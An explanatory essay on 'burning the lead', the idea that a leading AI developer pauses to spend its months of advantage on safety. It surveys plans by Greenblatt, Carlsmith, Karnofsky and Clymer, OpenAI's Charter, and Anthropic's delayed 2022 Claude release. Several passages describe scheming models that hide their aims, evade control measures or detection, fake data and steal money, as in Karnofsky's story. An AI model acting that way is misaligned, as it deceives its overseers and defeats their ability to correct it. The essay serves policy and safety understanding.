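# Burning the Lead: A Leading AI Developer Pausing for Safety near Dangerous Capabilities

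## What it means to spend a lead on safety

Burning the lead, also called spending the lead, is a proposal for how the developer with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) should act once its systems become dangerous. The developer would give up some or all of its advantage over its nearest competitor, usually a matter of months, and use that time to make its systems safe and release them cautiously before rivals catch up.

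A single company can spend its lead on safety without a treaty or a law. It needs to know how far ahead it is and be willing to stop, and the safety work it does in the extra months has to justify the delay.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. California has a legal definition that is easier to apply, in SB 53, a transparency law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer under the law, according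 to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53* (2025). This definition doesn't show which company is ahead, because two companies can use the same amount of computing power and end up with models of quite different ability.

The lead is the number of months the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. It is measured in months because capability has no natural scale, and a ten-point gap on one test may correspond to no gap on another. Months are also what a leader spends by pausing, since it loses one month of lead for each month it waits, provided its rival keeps to the same speed. The lead therefore depends on the rival as well as the leader. If the rival doubles its speed, a six-month lead becomes a three-month lead, even if the leader's models have not changed.

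Observers disagree about how long real leads have been, but planners have had to assume a length. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes a lead of two to nine months for Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead for safety work. A later roadmap for the same plan, by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, uses a wider range of one to twelve months, according to an online summary, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

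### Alignment and control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is monitoring it. Developers train a modern model on large amounts of text and then reward the answers they like, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. A model that has learned to produce approved answers may not have learned the aims behind them. The worst case is scheming, where an AI hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model would pass ordinary tests, which is a major reason alignment work is slow.

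Control means restricting and monitoring AI systems so that they cannot do serious harm even if they are misaligned. A developer might run a model on machines with no internet access, have a weaker and more trusted model read everything it does, and require a person to approve changes to important code. Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) makes a similar distinction between shaping an AI's motivations and restricting its options.

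Control lets a company get useful work out of a model that nobody fully trusts. Max-C is Greenblatt and Larsen's term for the highest level of ability at which control still works. Above it, either the model can evade the restrictions or the restrictions are so burdensome that its work is no longer worth having. A developer that wants to go beyond Max-C needs alignment.

### Why the danger rises when AI builds AI

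In automated AI R&D, AI systems do most of the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. If each generation speeds up the building of the next, the resulting loop is called recursive self-improvement. Most plans for burning a lead are meant for the period when AI R&D is automated.

Part of the worry is that when the next generation arrives in months instead of a year, people have less time to notice what is wrong with the present one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that under present race conditions humans are more likely than not to lose control. He says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that progress would be too fast, the systems too unfamiliar and their work too complex for people to understand. A misaligned system could also do harm more easily in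 a laboratory than in a chat window, because it would be writing the code and running the experiments that shape its successor. Greenblatt and Larsen think the dangerous period starts roughly when AI triples the pace of AI research labour.

The same models could be very good safety researchers, which complicates the timing of a pause. A month's pause with weak models yields a month of mostly human work, while the same pause with stronger models might yield far more but carry a higher risk. Greenblatt and Larsen would by default pause late, when AIs are nearly able to take over the research. The handoff comes after that, when humans let AI systems manage further development and safety work. Greenblatt's *How do we more safely defer to AIs* describes it as AIs doing virtually all of the work on their successors and also making the strategic decisions.

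### Carlsmith's case for waiting

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) sets out the basic argument for going slower. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which has a direct interest in the argument's conclusion, though he writes only for himself.

Carlsmith argues that safety work takes time. At each stage of development, somebody has to make sure that the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity, and the effort fails if those AIs arrive before the work is done. Giving the work to AIs makes it much faster, but how long they have still matters. Opponents can reply that no realistic path leads to such a disaster. Carlsmith says that those who admit some paths do are in effect proposing that "our plan is to die" in those cases.

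The argument rests on a model from Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build safely. It must keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation shows where its edge is, and capability restraint is the ability to stop there. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime that give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they must be able to stand still until the lamp has done its work. Burning the lead is one way for a company to pause until its safety range widens.

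On Carlsmith's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people alive today should want a slowdown of a few years at most, because if safe superintelligence (AI far more able than any human) would greatly lengthen lives, people who might have lived much longer die during every year of waiting. Carlsmith puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, from roughly 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. On this count, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhat less than one percentage point. For a pause of five to ten months, the required reduction is 0.3 to 0.6 points, or one to two points with Bostrom's higher figure of 2.5% a year. Anyone who thinks the danger is large should find that a modest requirement. The behaviour of rivals is a more serious problem for so short a pause.

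Carlsmith also warns against picturing one big pause, after which the race resumes as before. He prefers a standard that a developer has to meet at each new level of ability before proceeding. But a company that uses up its lead at one stage has none left for the next, unless it pulls ahead again.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking lead

Take, purely as an illustration, a leader that is L months ahead. It slows to a fraction s of its rivals' pace, and it wants to keep R months in reserve. Each month the rivals make one month's worth of progress and the leader makes s, so the lead shrinks by 1 − s. The slowdown can therefore last

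(L − R) / (1 − s) months.

With L = 6 and R = 1, a full stop (s = 0) lasts 5 months and half speed (s = 0.5) lasts 10. The reserve is there because the leader will still have to move carefully after the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen would use most of the lead but leave some time for the AIs that take over at the handoff. With L = 1, the bottom of their range, the reserve takes up the whole lead and leaves no time for a pause.

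A leading developer can spend five months of its lead by pausing for five months or by working at half speed for ten. If it reaches half speed by moving half of its researchers and computers to safety, both options provide the equivalent of five months of full effort on safety. The slower option gives the company more calendar time, which helps with experiments that can't be sped up, and newer models to study, but those models become more dangerous as the work goes on.

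The formula assumes that rivals keep their old pace. They may speed up, because the leader is no longer moving ahead and they can learn what works from its published results and released products. Suppose copying raises rivals to 1.25 times their old pace. A full stop can then last only 5 / 1.25 = 4 months. Running at half speed loses more time, since the gap closes by 0.75 months each month instead of 0.5, and the lead lasts fewer than seven months instead of ten.

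A slowdown uses up less of the lead if most of a rival's progress comes from models and methods that leak from the leader, because a slower leader gives the rival less to copy and the rival slows down too. Greenblatt and Larsen think an early slowdown would use up almost none of the lead in that situation, and that American companies might then do best to match China's pace.

Rivals with little computing power would take much longer to catch up. Carlsmith starts from an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as methods improve. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. The estimate is loose, ranging from five to fourteen months per halving, so the first project could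 take anywhere from under a year and a half to nearly four years. AI that automates research could also shorten these times. These calculations apply to small or illicit projects, but the length of a lead usually depends on another large company.

The leader also has to guess L, because companies do not show each other their best unreleased models. A company that thinks it is six months ahead but is only four months ahead will be a month behind after a five-month pause. It will then have done what Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even if that means falling behind. Some people might choose this deliberately, for instance because they refuse to be the ones who destroy humanity even if somebody else will do it anyway. Greenblatt and Larsen call a version of this "self immolation" and think it quite unlikely that any company's politics would allow it.

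### Four things "pause" can mean

Companies and journalists use the word for several different decisions, and only some of them spend the lead.

The strictest way to spend a lead is to stop training. The company's most capable model then stays as it is while rivals advance. A developer might also stop only part of training, halting pre-training, the first and largest stage, while continuing to improve existing models in later stages. The five months in the example assume that the developer has stopped everything that raises capability.

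A developer can also slow its training by doing fewer or smaller runs, or by spending longer on checks between them. Outsiders will struggle to confirm this because they would need to know how fast the developer would otherwise have gone.

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it internally and train its successor. Withholding release guards against misuse by outsiders and costs the company revenue, but on its own it does not reduce the company's lead in capability. The lead may even grow, because competitors cannot study the model. Withholding release also does little to reduce the risk from a misaligned model inside the company.

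Limiting internal use means restricting how the company's own staff and research systems use its strongest model. Once AI does much of the research, this can slow the next generation of models as surely as cutting training would. It also directly addresses the risk that a scheming model sabotages its successor.

SB 53 treats release and internal use as separate decisions. The committee's analysis defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must review their risk assessments and safeguards before they deploy a model and before they use it extensively themselves. They publish a report with each release but send confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the public learns much less about how a company uses its models internally than about the models it releases.

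### One leader or everyone

Burning the lead is one company's decision, while an agreed pause binds several companies, through a treaty or a government mandate, and can last far longer. Greenblatt's Plan A, which needs strong international cooperation, allows about ten years for safety work, compared with two to nine months under Plan C. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

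Carlsmith sees advantages in a company pausing alone. A single cautious company can do it without anyone having to build a powerful authority to police the others. But the company can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, which may not be long if everyone is racing, and the race to get a lead large enough to use this way can itself concentrate power. Kokotajlo is harsher. His group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a good ending in which developers pause on their own at the last minute to solve alignment, but in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez he warned that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

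Many people inside the companies also want an agreement. Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. An earlier Axios report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared their situation to a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

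Carlsmith thinks that comparison may be too gloomy. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. One estimates the chance of extinction at 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is rushing, this country should rush too, since that lowers the risk and gives it the world order it prefers. If the competitor is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may well not be worth that. Game theorists call this situation, where each side does best by matching the other, a stag hunt. It can lead to either mutual restraint or a race, depending on what each side expects the other to do.

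Mutual restraint works only if both sides believe in the danger. Carlsmith concedes that a rival who thinks the risk is imaginary may rush ahead anyway and refuse any deal. Burning the lead is most useful against such a rival, because the rival's beliefs don't matter while the lead lasts. The leader's own beliefs still matter a great deal. Greenblatt and Larsen assume a company willing to make large sacrifices for safety, but they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about companies that only claim to take the danger seriously, objects that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead.

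## The imaginary company Magma and OpenAI's Charter

Planning documents described a responsible developer with a lead as early as 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. In the Charter's scenario, that developer is another organisation, and OpenAI stops competing with it.

OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) becoming a race without enough time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The two organisations would settle the details case by case. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

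### How a laggard can lengthen someone else's lead

Under this promise, only the laggard makes a sacrifice, and the leader gains time. Suppose a leader has one rival three months behind it and another nine months behind. If the nearer rival stands down, the lead grows from three months to nine, and the leader can also use that rival's researchers and computers. It could then spend six months on safety and still be as far ahead as before. OpenAI required the leading project to be safety-conscious already, but set no other condition on how it should use the time.

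OpenAI made no matching promise for when it was ahead. It committed to safety research in general, but it also wrote that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A company that kept these commitments would try to take the lead and would stop competing only if a developer it trusted was ahead.

Short leads also make the trigger hard to apply. Suppose a rival has an even chance of reaching AGI within two years and OpenAI, six months behind, has an even chance within two and a half. No forecaster can estimate odds precisely enough to tell these positions apart, so OpenAI's managers could sincerely believe they were tied or ahead, and the clause would never apply.

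In *Our principles*, which OpenAI published on 26 April 2026, its chief executive, Altman (2026), neither repeats the promise nor withdraws it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, a report for Euronews, points out that the principles no longer mention stepping aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say what would trigger such a period, and OpenAI could do all of this while still competing. He also writes that he wants to keep power over AI out of the hands of a few companies, which fits badly with a clause that would have pooled two leading developers' efforts in one project.

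### Magma

*How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) looks at the problem from the side of an imaginary leading company called Magma, a name Holden Karnofsky took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, kept the discussion concrete by assuming that the decisive events happen soon, in a world otherwise much like today's.

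Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world. It would train the AI in the usual way, with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. It has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something comparable. This lead is generally longer than the two to nine months that Greenblatt later assumed for Plan C.

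Karnofsky also assumed that this training method, with no special precautions, would produce AIs that try to overpower humanity, and that punishing bad behaviour whenever it appeared would mostly teach them to wait for a better opportunity. Magma therefore faces what he calls action risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe. If it refuses to build such AI, it faces inaction risk, the chance that a less careful company builds it instead. Karnofsky gives Magma the goal of lowering inaction risk without causing a catastrophe itself.

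Karnofsky's sequel, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022), puts Magma's aims in order. Its main aim at first is to produce some AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Meanwhile, it tightens security so that neither hackers nor its own AIs can steal its models. It also looks for deals with other companies, including mergers, and publishes what it learns about the danger.

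Once Magma has a system it can trust, it turns to the risk from everyone else. It uses the system to patch security holes, watch for misaligned AIs elsewhere, help governments enforce agreements, and work out how to align the next, stronger system. The final phase begins when there is no longer a serious risk of misaligned AI running the world.

Magma burns some months of its lead developing a safe system, then tries to use that system to gain more time. If safe AIs are working throughout the economy, a dangerous new AI will find fewer security holes and face more competition for money and influence. That gives Magma more time before its next step, and Karnofsky thinks there could be many such rounds. But the safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, have to remain at least as powerful as the unsafe ones, so Magma must keep improving its models. Its lead of six months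 to two years is only the gap between its first transformative system and anyone else's, and the whole process could last longer.

Karnofsky admits the set-up is relatively optimistic. Magma has good intentions, and an imaginary agency that monitors AI companies trusts it. If gentler measures failed, the agency might urge governments to suppress dangerous projects, even by cyberattack or the threat of force, and Magma might support it. As a last resort, Magma and the agency might argue for deploying a system with a real chance of catastrophe because others were about to deploy worse ones. Karnofsky wants a high bar for that decision, since whoever makes it may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. The same bias could distort more ordinary decisions, such as a company's judgement that it is careful enough to deserve its lead.

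Karnofsky's plainest description of burning the lead is a short example in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023). In it, a company is so far ahead that competitors would need months to match its AI. The company puts enormous resources into safety research, including its money, its best people and its AI systems, which can do work like that of top human scientists. It hopes to find safety measures that it can publish for everyone to use.

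Publishing safety methods makes it less harmful for a leader to lose its lead. Secret methods protect the world only while the leader stays ahead, whereas rivals that use published methods are less dangerous when they catch up. This depends on rivals being willing to use the methods, which usually carry a safety tax, meaning extra time, money or lost performance. A company trying to overtake the leader will accept only a small tax, so the leader may do more good by reducing a method's tax than by making the method slightly better.

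### OpenAI's gradualism and Scott Alexander's objection

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, so it would release successively stronger models and learn from each. It promised to become more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. If the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits, for instance because the releases sped up an unsafe race, it would significantly change its plans.

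OpenAI singled out AI that can accelerate science, including the development of AI itself, and thought that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at "critical junctures". It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and it cited the Charter clause among the arrangements meant to keep its incentives sound. OpenAI described the slowdown as a future, joint effort and gave no test for when it should begin.

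The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He argued that a company that believed in gradual release would put out one model, then wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. The only gradualism Alexander saw was that OpenAI was not doing lots of secret research and releasing it all at once. The release dates are relevant evidence because OpenAI's argument for gradualism was about releases, and its own left little time to learn from each model.

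Alexander then guessed at the reasoning that might justify the pace. Suppose "the good people" are two years ahead of "the bad people" and can burn that lead whenever they like. If they burn it now, alignment researchers get two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying bad words. If they wait until just before dangerous AI arrives, the researchers get two more years to study how to stop advanced AI from making superweapons. The extra time would be more useful later, so the good people should go at full speed now and stop later.

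He doubted nearly every step. OpenAI's apparent leads had vanished within months, as Google, Facebook and Anthropic produced comparable language models and small startups matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing AIs. Companies that had been racing would also have to start behaving responsibly just when their lead was most valuable.

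Competing for a lead can also use up more time than the lead provides. Alexander noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, though he thought this was something of an overreaction. If the contest for first place caused a quarter of that shift, it would have used up three years to gain a two-year lead. That would be worthwhile only if two late years were more valuable than three early ones. Even then, the leader would have to keep its lead and be willing to use it.

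### Clymer's playbook

The safety researcher Josh Clymer reused the name Magma in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), a playbook for a responsible AI developer that is within a few months of the frontier. This Magma cares only about preventing disasters on the scale of a takeover by AIs or by a small group of people. Clymer assumes developers can automate AI R&D within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

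Magma tries to reduce the risk from its own AI and from everybody else's. To reduce the risk from others, it can protect its models from theft, share its safety methods, campaign for regulation, coordinate with rivals and help build defences. It also wants access to more powerful AI, because that helps with all its other goals. These goals compete for the same people and computers, so Clymer pictures Magma adjusting a set of knobs. One controls how fast it advances its AI, another how much it prepares for future dangers instead of dealing with present ones, and the rest how it divides its safety work among projects.

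Clymer recommends that Magma advance roughly as fast as it can until AI speeds up AI software research about threefold, giving up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety. He concedes that this sounds reckless, but argues that AI before that point is probably too weak to cause an extreme disaster and that a slower Magma would not make others slow down. Stronger models would also bring Magma revenue, influence and better evidence of the risks.

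Magma would spend most of its safety budget in this period on preparation, especially warning the public, getting ready to use AIs for safety research and building very strong security. Clymer also expects most safety progress to come late. If AI help made research ten times faster, eight months would yield 80 months of ordinary progress. He thinks a developer that suddenly received such help today would waste much of it, because few people have worked out how to check an AI's safety research.

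As AI becomes more capable, advancing brings more danger and fewer benefits. Clymer therefore thinks that Magma should probably slow down considerably at some point after the threefold speed-up, though he finds it hard to say when. He expects the period to end in one of three ways:

- Magma hands its research over to AIs that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its own staff.
- Frontier developers agree on a pause of more than about four months.
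- Magma slows down alone and accepts that rivals will overtake it, which Clymer calls self-destruction.

Clymer would always choose the joint pause if it were plausible. Otherwise, his advice depends on Magma's position. A company among the leaders should continue towards the handoff, because it can do useful research on strong models, acquire more computing power and still stop later. A company that is likely to fall decisively behind should stop and put far more into safety and public warnings. If it is six months behind, it may have only a few months to influence the leader before the leader removes humans from the research. Stopping would also make its warnings more credible, since officials might otherwise suspect it of trying to slow the leader so that it could catch up.

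Clymer holds these last rules weakly. Oddly, they make the laggard the company that stops outright, as in OpenAI's Charter, although Clymer's laggard campaigns for government action, whereas OpenAI promised to help the leader. Plan C instead expects the leader to stop.

### Whether a leader would know when to stop

In the comments under *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a reader asked Karnofsky whether a company that had prioritized capabilities to stay ahead would know when to pause. The reader also feared that every AGI company would see itself as the careful one and treat that as a reason to continue. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He replied that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to choose reasonably well, but that in practice a lot of work on safety standards had to come first.

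The story at the centre of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* makes the objection look stronger. In it, AIs fake data to make their new algorithms look good, and some steal money after their owners tell them to earn it. Companies train the AIs not to do this, and incidents become rare. One employee then wants to build a model ten times larger and cites the falling number of incidents as proof of safety. A colleague answers that the AIs may just be getting better at avoiding detection, and that the team studying their internal workings still cannot explain one old theft. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. A leader that waits for alarming incidents may see fewer of them as the danger grows.

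Stopping too early is also risky, because a leader that uses up its lead pausing over a model that turns out to be harmless may have none left for a dangerous one. Managers who know this have a reason to treat each ambiguous sign as a false alarm.

The best reply is that a company can choose its stopping point in advance and tie it to what its AIs can do. A model's abilities are usually easier to measure than its honesty, and a company that has to stop at a given level cannot use a low incident count as an excuse to continue. Clymer's threefold speed-up could serve as such a rule, as could the public standards OpenAI wanted for stopping a training run. Alexander made a similar suggestion about the Charter. He asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI and which projects were safety-conscious, and he urged OpenAI to publish firmer triggers so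 that it could not change its criteria later. Karnofsky later worked on Anthropic's written safety policy.

A company can also look for problems before an incident occurs. Karnofsky suggests that Magma take AI-written code that has passed its normal checks and examine it with a hundred times the usual effort. He also proposes giving an AI a chance to take over a virtual environment. Magma would commit in advance to spending $10 million on running the environment, whatever the AI did, and would not punish it for taking over. A misaligned AI would then have a reason to reveal itself. If the audits found problems, Karnofsky would want Magma to conclude that its methods were failing and warn others, instead of just training the behaviour away.

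Such tests and rules still leave room for error and evasion. A misaligned AI might behave well in the virtual environment in the hope that later AIs will gain more, although Karnofsky thinks that would be an unattractive gamble. Clymer calls his threefold figure fairly arbitrary, and a company that measures its own research speed can always argue that it has not quite reached it. Karnofsky also warned in the comments that companies may skip expensive precautions when competition is intense and AIs are hiding the evidence of risk. A company can easily rewrite its threshold, but if the threshold is public and precise, outsiders can at least notice the change, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have told whether the Charter's conditions had been met.

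## Why Anthropic was founded, and the Claude it held back in 2022

OpenAI's Charter committed it to stand aside for a safer leader, but in 2021 seven people who had left OpenAI founded a competitor, Anthropic. They were led by Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the founders left mainly because OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and the founders did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Altman.

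Amodei described Anthropic's founding in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said that in 2019 and 2020, he and his future co-founders noticed that AI systems got better at all kinds of tasks when developers gave them more computing power and data. Models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train at the time, and the group forecast that the trend would continue at costs of up to $10 billion. They also concluded that developers had to take great care with such an important and unpredictable technology. Amodei did not think OpenAI's leadership was doing so.

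If scale drives progress, a cautious company cannot stop AI by refusing to build it. "Anyone can build it if they have enough money," Amodei told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile. Anthropic's founders decided to build AI themselves and try to change how everyone else built it.

### Why Anthropic builds what it calls dangerous

The fullest early statement of the reasoning is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic wrote there that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI to behave well, and that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy systems they had no good reason to trust. It then gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models:

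- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles.
- Researchers need to learn how safety methods hold up as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

Anthropic said it faced a difficult trade-off. It had to make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would badly slow that research by limiting the most safety-conscious researchers to systems far behind the frontier.

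These reasons support staying near the frontier, but they do not show that a safety-minded company has to be first. A laboratory whose best model is six months behind the leader's can still run nearly all the same experiments. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* found the worldview cogent but disagreed most about how likely the strategy was to accelerate a race and how bad that would be.

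Even a place near the front requires a great deal of money. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and he expected models to cost about $1 billion that year. Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in a junior role in late 2022, hoping to help plan beneficial uses of Claude. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls finding by November that managers had mostly settled on uses such as automating customer support. These would bring in revenue, which would help Anthropic raise money, train bigger models and do more research. His account is from memory and covers a short period, but it shows how a company that wants large models for safety research ends up competing for customers.

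### The race to the top

Amodei argues for leading because it lets Anthropic influence the rest of the industry, an idea he calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices attract talented people, so competitors copy them. Published risk analyses help the public oversee the whole industry.

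Amodei's best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also cites Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies within months.

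Those policies are evidence that companies copy one another, but they do not show that companies will keep to what they copy. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments had to set the thresholds.

The market also rewards some kinds of caution much more than others. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was showing that "a safer technology makes more money". Where that is true, companies have a commercial reason to be safe and don't have to give up a lead. Customers may well pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. They have less reason to pay for a month-long pause in improving an unreleased model, and they may never hear about the pause.

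A company that gives up its lead may also lose some of its power to set an example. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others. Yet restraint by the leader is also the example that would matter most, and a company that never gives up any of its lead cannot set it. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House agreed safety commitments with AI companies in September 2026. That claim is stronger than the one in Amodei's footnote, and a company that believed it would have a reason never to fall behind.

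### What Anthropic did and did not promise

In *Core views*, Anthropic said it would soon make externally verifiable commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It did not promise to use up a lead on safety work. The condition depends on the model's safety, not on how far behind competitors are, so read literally it would stop Anthropic even if a rival were about to overtake it. The scaling policy grew out of this plan, and Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead came in a later version of that policy.

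Anthropic also described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable and "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. If the truth were slightly less bleak, everyone might halt progress to work on safety. Both responses are collective, and Anthropic did not write that it would stop first and alone.

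Anthropic wrote that it should always assume it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. It gave no test for deciding which scenario it was in. The rule is cautious, but Amodei told Perrigo that he would want "very strong evidence" before warning officials of a clear and present danger, and that he could not credibly give such a warning in 2024. A company in this position can suspect the worst, lack the evidence to warn officials, and keep building.

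Amodei makes a firmer promise in his November 2026 essay. He thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He believes that safe AI is possible, but writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". That would mean abandoning the enterprise rather than pausing temporarily to burn a lead. The announcements of 2026, including Anthropic's decision to delay its next large training run, went further than any of these earlier statements.

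### The chatbot that stayed inside

*Core views* comes closest to describing a lead being burned in its account of the first version of Claude. Anthropic trained that model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller. The reader quoted above took this to mean that Claude was still a bit ahead.

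Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release because the technology was so new that the company was not sure of its safety properties, and because it was not sure it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". Perrigo gives more weight to the race, which Amodei feared would lead to bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic*, an article for the Indian magazine *Open*, that staff debated the release on Slack. Some worried that if Claude succeeded, other laboratories would rush out their own chatbots and nobody would spend much time testing the next models.

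Amodei puts the delay at roughly six months, which fits a decision at the end of the summer of 2022 and a launch in March 2023. The delay is ten months to a year if counted from the spring, when Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic would have spent part of that time preparing any product, so six months is a fairer measure of what it gave up.

Anthropic has said little about what it did with the time. Perrigo mentions continued internal safety testing, and *Core views* mentions safety research, but neither links the extra months to a specific discovery or fix. Vendrov's recollections suggest that the company was also planning its commercial products before ChatGPT appeared. None of these accounts describes Anthropic stopping training.

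OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months after Amodei's decision. The rush of investment that followed was the race he had wanted to avoid. The timing was especially bad for Anthropic because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had led a $580 million investment in the company that April, had collapsed 19 days earlier. Perrigo estimates that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said in 2025 that it had real commercial consequences but had also set the company's culture.

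After that, as Singh points out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow OpenAI down. Anthropic tested it with partners, including the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and formally launched it in March 2023. So the delay could help avoid a race only during about its first half. From then on, the remaining reasons for it were safety testing and the time needed to build a product.

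"I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo. "But it's not totally clear-cut." He compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma and said he wanted to change the incentives so that no company faced it. The comparison makes the decision look a little better than it was, because Anthropic did not know what OpenAI was about to do. A company that holds back a product to prevent a race needs to know whether a competitor has a similar one nearly ready, and OpenAI did.

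Anthropic gave up the chance to be first to market, and with it a great deal of money and fame. It is much less clear that it gave up any lead in capability, because it kept using the model internally and judged its lead against publicly available systems, not whatever OpenAI had in its laboratory. Of the four kinds of pause, this was a withheld release. It cost Anthropic revenue that could have paid for larger models, so it may have slowed the company indirectly.

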